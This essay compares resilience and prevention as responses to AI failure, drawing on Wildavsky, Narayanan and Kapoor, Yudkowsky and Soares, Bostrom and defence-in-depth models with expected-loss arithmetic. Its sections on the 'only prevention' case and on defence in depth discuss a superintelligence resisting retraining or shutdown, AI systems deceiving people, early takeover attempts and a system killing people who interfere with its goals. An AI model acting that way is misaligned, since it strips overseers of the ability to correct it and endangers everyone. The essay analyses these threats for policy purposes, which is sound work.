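Resilience measures, such as backup generators and paper triage lists, compete with prevention for government money, skilled people and ministers' attention. Prevention means work that makes a serious AI failure less likely, such as alignment research, safeguards or limits on development. Some researchers want to move a lot of effort towards resilience. Others think almost all of it should go to prevention, because nobody would be left to recover from the worst failure.

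### Anticipation and resilience

Safety experts argued about this choice long before modern AI. Four days after the Three Mile Island accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended risk-taking in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*. He contrasted anticipation, which removes dangers before they do harm, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. Lodge (2009) describes how, for natural disasters, anticipation includes deciding how strong to make the defences, while resilience includes dealing with the aftermath.

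In an article for the economics site Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that prevention, which they call anticipation, works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, that people can apply to problems nobody predicted. For example, a supplier can test its triage model for missed cases of sepsis only if somebody has thought of that mistake, but nurses who can triage patients without the model are useful whatever mistake it makes.

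Wildavsky worried that a society could spend so much guarding against every danger it could imagine that it would have little left for the one it had missed. But he wanted a balance, and he accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload the people who had to respond. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already made an exception for times when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, because society would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still held that resilience is usually better but that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

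Wildavsky's main argument for resilience was that people learn from errors. They can learn only from errors that somebody survives, so how well the argument applies to AI depends heavily on how many serious failures would be survivable.

### The case for putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton University, made the case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It rests on four premises:

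- Capable models will spread. Many organisations already know how to build them, and the cost keeps falling.
- Restrictions are brittle. If society relies on keeping AI in a few hands, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole defence.
- Alignment is one defence among many. People can misuse an aligned model, and many of the best places to stop them are outside the model, such as the companies that sell dangerous materials.
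- Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify severe restrictions, so governments should prefer measures that help whatever AI turns out to be.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say that it must become central. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

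The premise about spread is strong for misuse, because a criminal can wait a few months for an open-weight model. It is weaker for loss of control, which could begin inside the company that builds the first dangerous model, before anyone else has a copy.

Part of the argument that restrictions are brittle is that they can make people complacent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions to a dam, and warn that the damage will be greater when it breaks if nobody has prepared. But even a restriction that lasts only six months is useful if people spend that time preparing. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think well-run government tests of models before release could give defenders more time.

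Even if the premise about probability is right, a government that puts resilience ahead of limits on development has to judge that an unsurvivable failure is fairly unlikely, or that limits would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold views of this kind. They call the danger from a misaligned superintelligence "speculative" and expect people to stay in control because, they argue, organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

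*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. This is reasonable evidence that those agents could not do open-ended research alone, but weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2030.

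The two sides also use "resilience" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to cover measures that make harm less likely after a shock, legal protection for whistleblowers, and research on AI risks. Disaster researchers would call some of this prevention, so the two sides disagree less about budgets than it seems from their slogans.

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to legislate, pay and cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. If they are right, governments may choose restrictions even where resilience would work better.

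### The case that only prevention counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take nearly the opposite position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die* adds that their conclusion covers any group, anywhere, that builds it with anything like current techniques. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

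1. Companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people, and may succeed.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system want what people want, so it will probably want something else.
3. It will be able to defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. Everyone will therefore die, wherever somebody builds it, so the only defence is not to build it.

The third step rules out resilience because every society would be equally helpless. The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that people can stop everyone from building it, since prevention would otherwise fail too.

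Yudkowsky defended part of this reasoning in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) by comparing superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but they can't reach it to fix it after launch. NASA could send new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, but in 1982 a faulty command disrupted the aiming of the lander's antenna, and NASA lost its only means of correcting the mistake. People correct mistakes in AI by retraining a system or switching it off, and a superintelligence might prevent both. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the argument distinguishes between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer".

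Critics reply that people can learn a lot before the critical attempt. The discussion under *Irretrievability* quotes earlier remarks by three AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith. Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at deception, and Carlsmith suggests that people might catch an early takeover attempt. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this, but that people may still not learn enough, since a superintelligence may behave unlike the weaker systems they practised on.

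So the disagreement is about quantity, as one participant points out, and analogies can't settle it. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the faulty command, so engineers sometimes succeed at things they can't repair. But space probes don't try to outwit their engineers, as an AI might. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, treats the book's case as unproven, which seems fair.

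The AI researcher David Krueger applies the same reasoning to resilience. In *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026), he says extinction could be more likely than not and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He writes that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

That is true, but the argument is weaker than it sounds. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent, a hospital's fallback keeps 98 percent of its value, and even at 50 percent it keeps half. To show that prevention should come first, Krueger also needs to show that an extra dollar or researcher would reduce the chance of extinction by a useful amount.

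### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A society might also face a disaster it could not absorb even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of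 at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today, and no country has a fallback for thousands of destroyed cities. AI could cause a milder version of this problem if it made biological weapons easy to make.

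Bostrom thinks most partial remedies would do little. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the few who remain could be enough to cause it. He argues that general protection would require far stronger policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for suspicious activity. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

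He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but they are large. A government that could watch everyone all the time might be impossible to remove, so a bad one could itself be a permanent disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments have overreached before. American officials once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and encryption later made online banking possible.

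Encryption never let one person kill a million others, though, so the precedent applies only to less dangerous technologies. Past survival is not very reassuring either, because nobody would be left to discuss it if humanity had already invented a technology that wiped it out. But we would also have survived if no such technology were possible. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

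### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. This definition of resilience is much narrower than the usual one. A hospital's fallback would mostly count as response, while an isolated community with years of stored food would count as resilience.

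A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers:

p = c × g × e

The chance of extinction is c × g × e, where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If c is 10 percent, g is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. Halving any one of the three halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which is easiest to halve, regardless of its size.

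Defence in depth is a better strategy for a large budget than for a small one, because each further halving of the risk within a layer usually costs more than the last. Suppose successive halvings cost $1, $2, $4 and $8 billion for prevention, $3 and $6 billion for response, and $5 and $10 billion for resilience. With $3 billion, the best plan is to spend it all on prevention, which pays for two halvings and cuts the risk to a quarter. With $15 billion, prevention alone would cut the risk to a sixteenth, but spreading the money over all three layers would pay for the five cheapest halvings and cut it to a thirty-second.

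How to divide the effort also depends on the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money spent on lowering g would be wasted. Their AI example is a system that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals, and that could search for survivors and anticipate their plans. If g and e are both close to 100 percent for that system, and nobody can lower them much, the halving rule implies that the money should go to prevention, as Yudkowsky and Soares would also conclude. For a faulty triage model, all three layers have a good chance of stopping the danger, so the same rule supports a mixture.

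### What the choice depends on

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer can change. Suppose the chance of a survivable AI failure is 8 percent, with damage of 100, and the chance of an unsurvivable one is 2 percent, with damage of 1,000. The expected loss is

0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 8 + 20 = 28

| Change | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Halve the damage from survivable failures | 4 |
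| Halve both probabilities | 14 |
| Cut both probabilities by a tenth | 2.8 |
| Halve only the chance of a survivable failure | 4 |
| Halve only the chance of an unsurvivable failure | 10 |
| Make half of the unsurvivable failures survivable | 9 |

Prevention looks far better than resilience if it can halve both probabilities, but worse if it can cut them by only a tenth. The two options break even if prevention cuts both probabilities by one seventh (4 ÷ 28), or about 14 percent.

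The last row shows that some work on coping can reduce the worst losses. If people can detect a dangerous system early and shut it down, a failure that would have been unsurvivable becomes survivable, though still very bad. Stored food and backup power could help if they made leaders more willing to order a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody can make a superintelligence's failure survivable in this way. If they are right, the case in the last row is impossible.

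The break-even point depends heavily on the share of failures that are unsurvivable. Call that share u, and keep the total chance of failure at 10 percent. To do as much good as halving survivable damage, prevention must cut both probabilities by

(1 − u) ÷ (2 × (1 + 9u))

| Share of failures that are unsurvivable | Cut that prevention must achieve |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 14% |
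| 50% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would put themselves near the top of this table, and Yudkowsky and Soares would put themselves at or below the bottom. Each side's priorities make sense given its view of u, so the two sides are unlikely to settle much by arguing about budgets.

The choice also depends on how much the same spending would achieve in each area. Suppose a billion dollars spent on resilience would halve survivable damage, while a billion spent on prevention would cut both probabilities by 5 percent. Resilience would avoid a loss of 4 and prevention only 1.4, even though unsurvivable failures account for 20 of the original 28. If the billion spent on prevention could instead cut both probabilities by 30 percent, it would avoid a loss of 8.4, making prevention the better choice. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, and the true figure probably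 changes as researchers solve the easier problems.

The damage figure of 1,000 is partly a moral judgement. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would rule out might use a million instead, and prevention would then need to achieve a cut of only 0.02 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI policy. They argue that there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one, and that people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to set a budget with the formula, but the formula is still useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about.

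The benefits of prevention and resilience can't simply be added together. Halving both probabilities avoids 14 and halving survivable damage avoids 4, but doing both avoids 16, not 18, because prevention leaves fewer failures for resilience to make less harmful. This calculation assumes neither kind of work changes how people behave.

### Does resilience encourage recklessness?

In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. A company might release a model sooner if it expects society to cope, and a hospital with a good fallback might hand more decisions to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) includes resilience in its plan for AI but warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

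The evidence from insurance is mixed and applies to AI only by analogy. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that car insurance had led to more traffic deaths in the United States. But in 2017 Paul Hudson and colleagues studied households in Germany and the United States and found no sign that insurance against natural disasters made people prepare less.

In the numerical example, halving the damage from survivable failures reduces the expected loss from 28 to 24. That gain would vanish if people then became careless enough to raise the probabilities of both survivable and unsurvivable failures by a sixth. If carelessness raised only the probability of a survivable failure, that probability would have to double to cancel the gain. Carelessness is therefore most worrying at the few companies that could cause an unsurvivable failure.

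AI developers may be the least likely to take more risks because a hospital has a fallback. Moral hazard is strongest when the person taking the risk is also the one protected. A fallback protects patients, and the developer was probably not paying for most of their injuries anyway. Making developers legally liable for the harm they cause would give them a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on how well society copes.

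### Does confidence in safeguards discourage preparation?

Flood walls, a popular example of moral hazard, are better evidence of a danger in prevention than in resilience, because they keep water out rather than help people cope with it. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US government approved stronger defences. Raymond Burby, a planning researcher, reported in 2006 that only 21 percent of the project's expected benefits came from protecting existing property. The rest came from new building that the defences would make possible. People did build there, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences and flooded about 80 percent of the city.

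The flood walls in New Orleans reduced the number of floods but increased the damage a flood could do. Similarly, an AI model with an excellent safety record attracts more users, who then see less reason to pay for a fallback.

Complacency would have to be severe to outweigh the benefit of prevention in the example. If prevention halves both probabilities, survivable damage would have to rise from 100 to 450 to bring the expected loss back to 28. Most of the gain comes from avoiding unsurvivable failures, for which preparation makes no difference by definition. If every failure were survivable, damage would only have to double to cancel the benefit. So complacency is a serious objection to safeguards against outages and shared errors, but a much weaker objection to preventing a hostile superintelligence.

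A government can limit complacency by requiring exercises and fallbacks however good the safety record is, as aviation authorities do for pilots. This is politically difficult because the expense looks like waste after ten years without a serious failure.

### Do defensive tools help attackers?

An AI system that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or a criminal exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic because similar tools have existed for years. Fuzzers, which feed unexpected data into software to see whether it crashes, are far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

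Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Defenders' access to their own systems gives them an advantage only if they have the staff to use it, and a small hospital may not.

Defence is harder in biology than in software, because a software company can sometimes send out a repair within hours, while testing, producing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Bostrom warns that for some technologies, destruction might permanently keep its advantage over defence. In those cases, giving everyone the same tools would help attackers more than defenders.

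Bostrom suggests trying to control the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends delaying wide access to AI abilities that favour attackers and strengthening AI for defence in the meantime. The delay is prevention and the defensive work is resilience, and each makes the other more useful. The plan needs enough time, and the people who control access need a reliable way to tell defenders from attackers.

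### Can one measure serve both aims?

Many measures serve both resilience and prevention. An incident report can prompt other developers to check their own systems, as OpenAI's announcement did at Anthropic, and hospitals can use it to decide when to switch to their fallbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, incident reporting, technical expertise in government and international cooperation among the policies they expect to help however AI develops. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend dealing with underlying problems, such as bad global governance, that weaken all the layers of defence at once. These policies are a sensible place to start because a government can adopt them without first deciding how likely an unsurvivable failure is.

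Other measures reduce one danger but increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition and more open models, so that society does not depend on a few suppliers. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Licensing only a few companies would let officials watch those companies more closely, but more services would share each model and fail together.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend proceeding cautiously with open models and being ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so changing course would affect only later models. Competition between several closed suppliers would be easier to reverse and would provide some of the same protection against shared outages, though outside researchers would have less access to the models and might find fewer faults.
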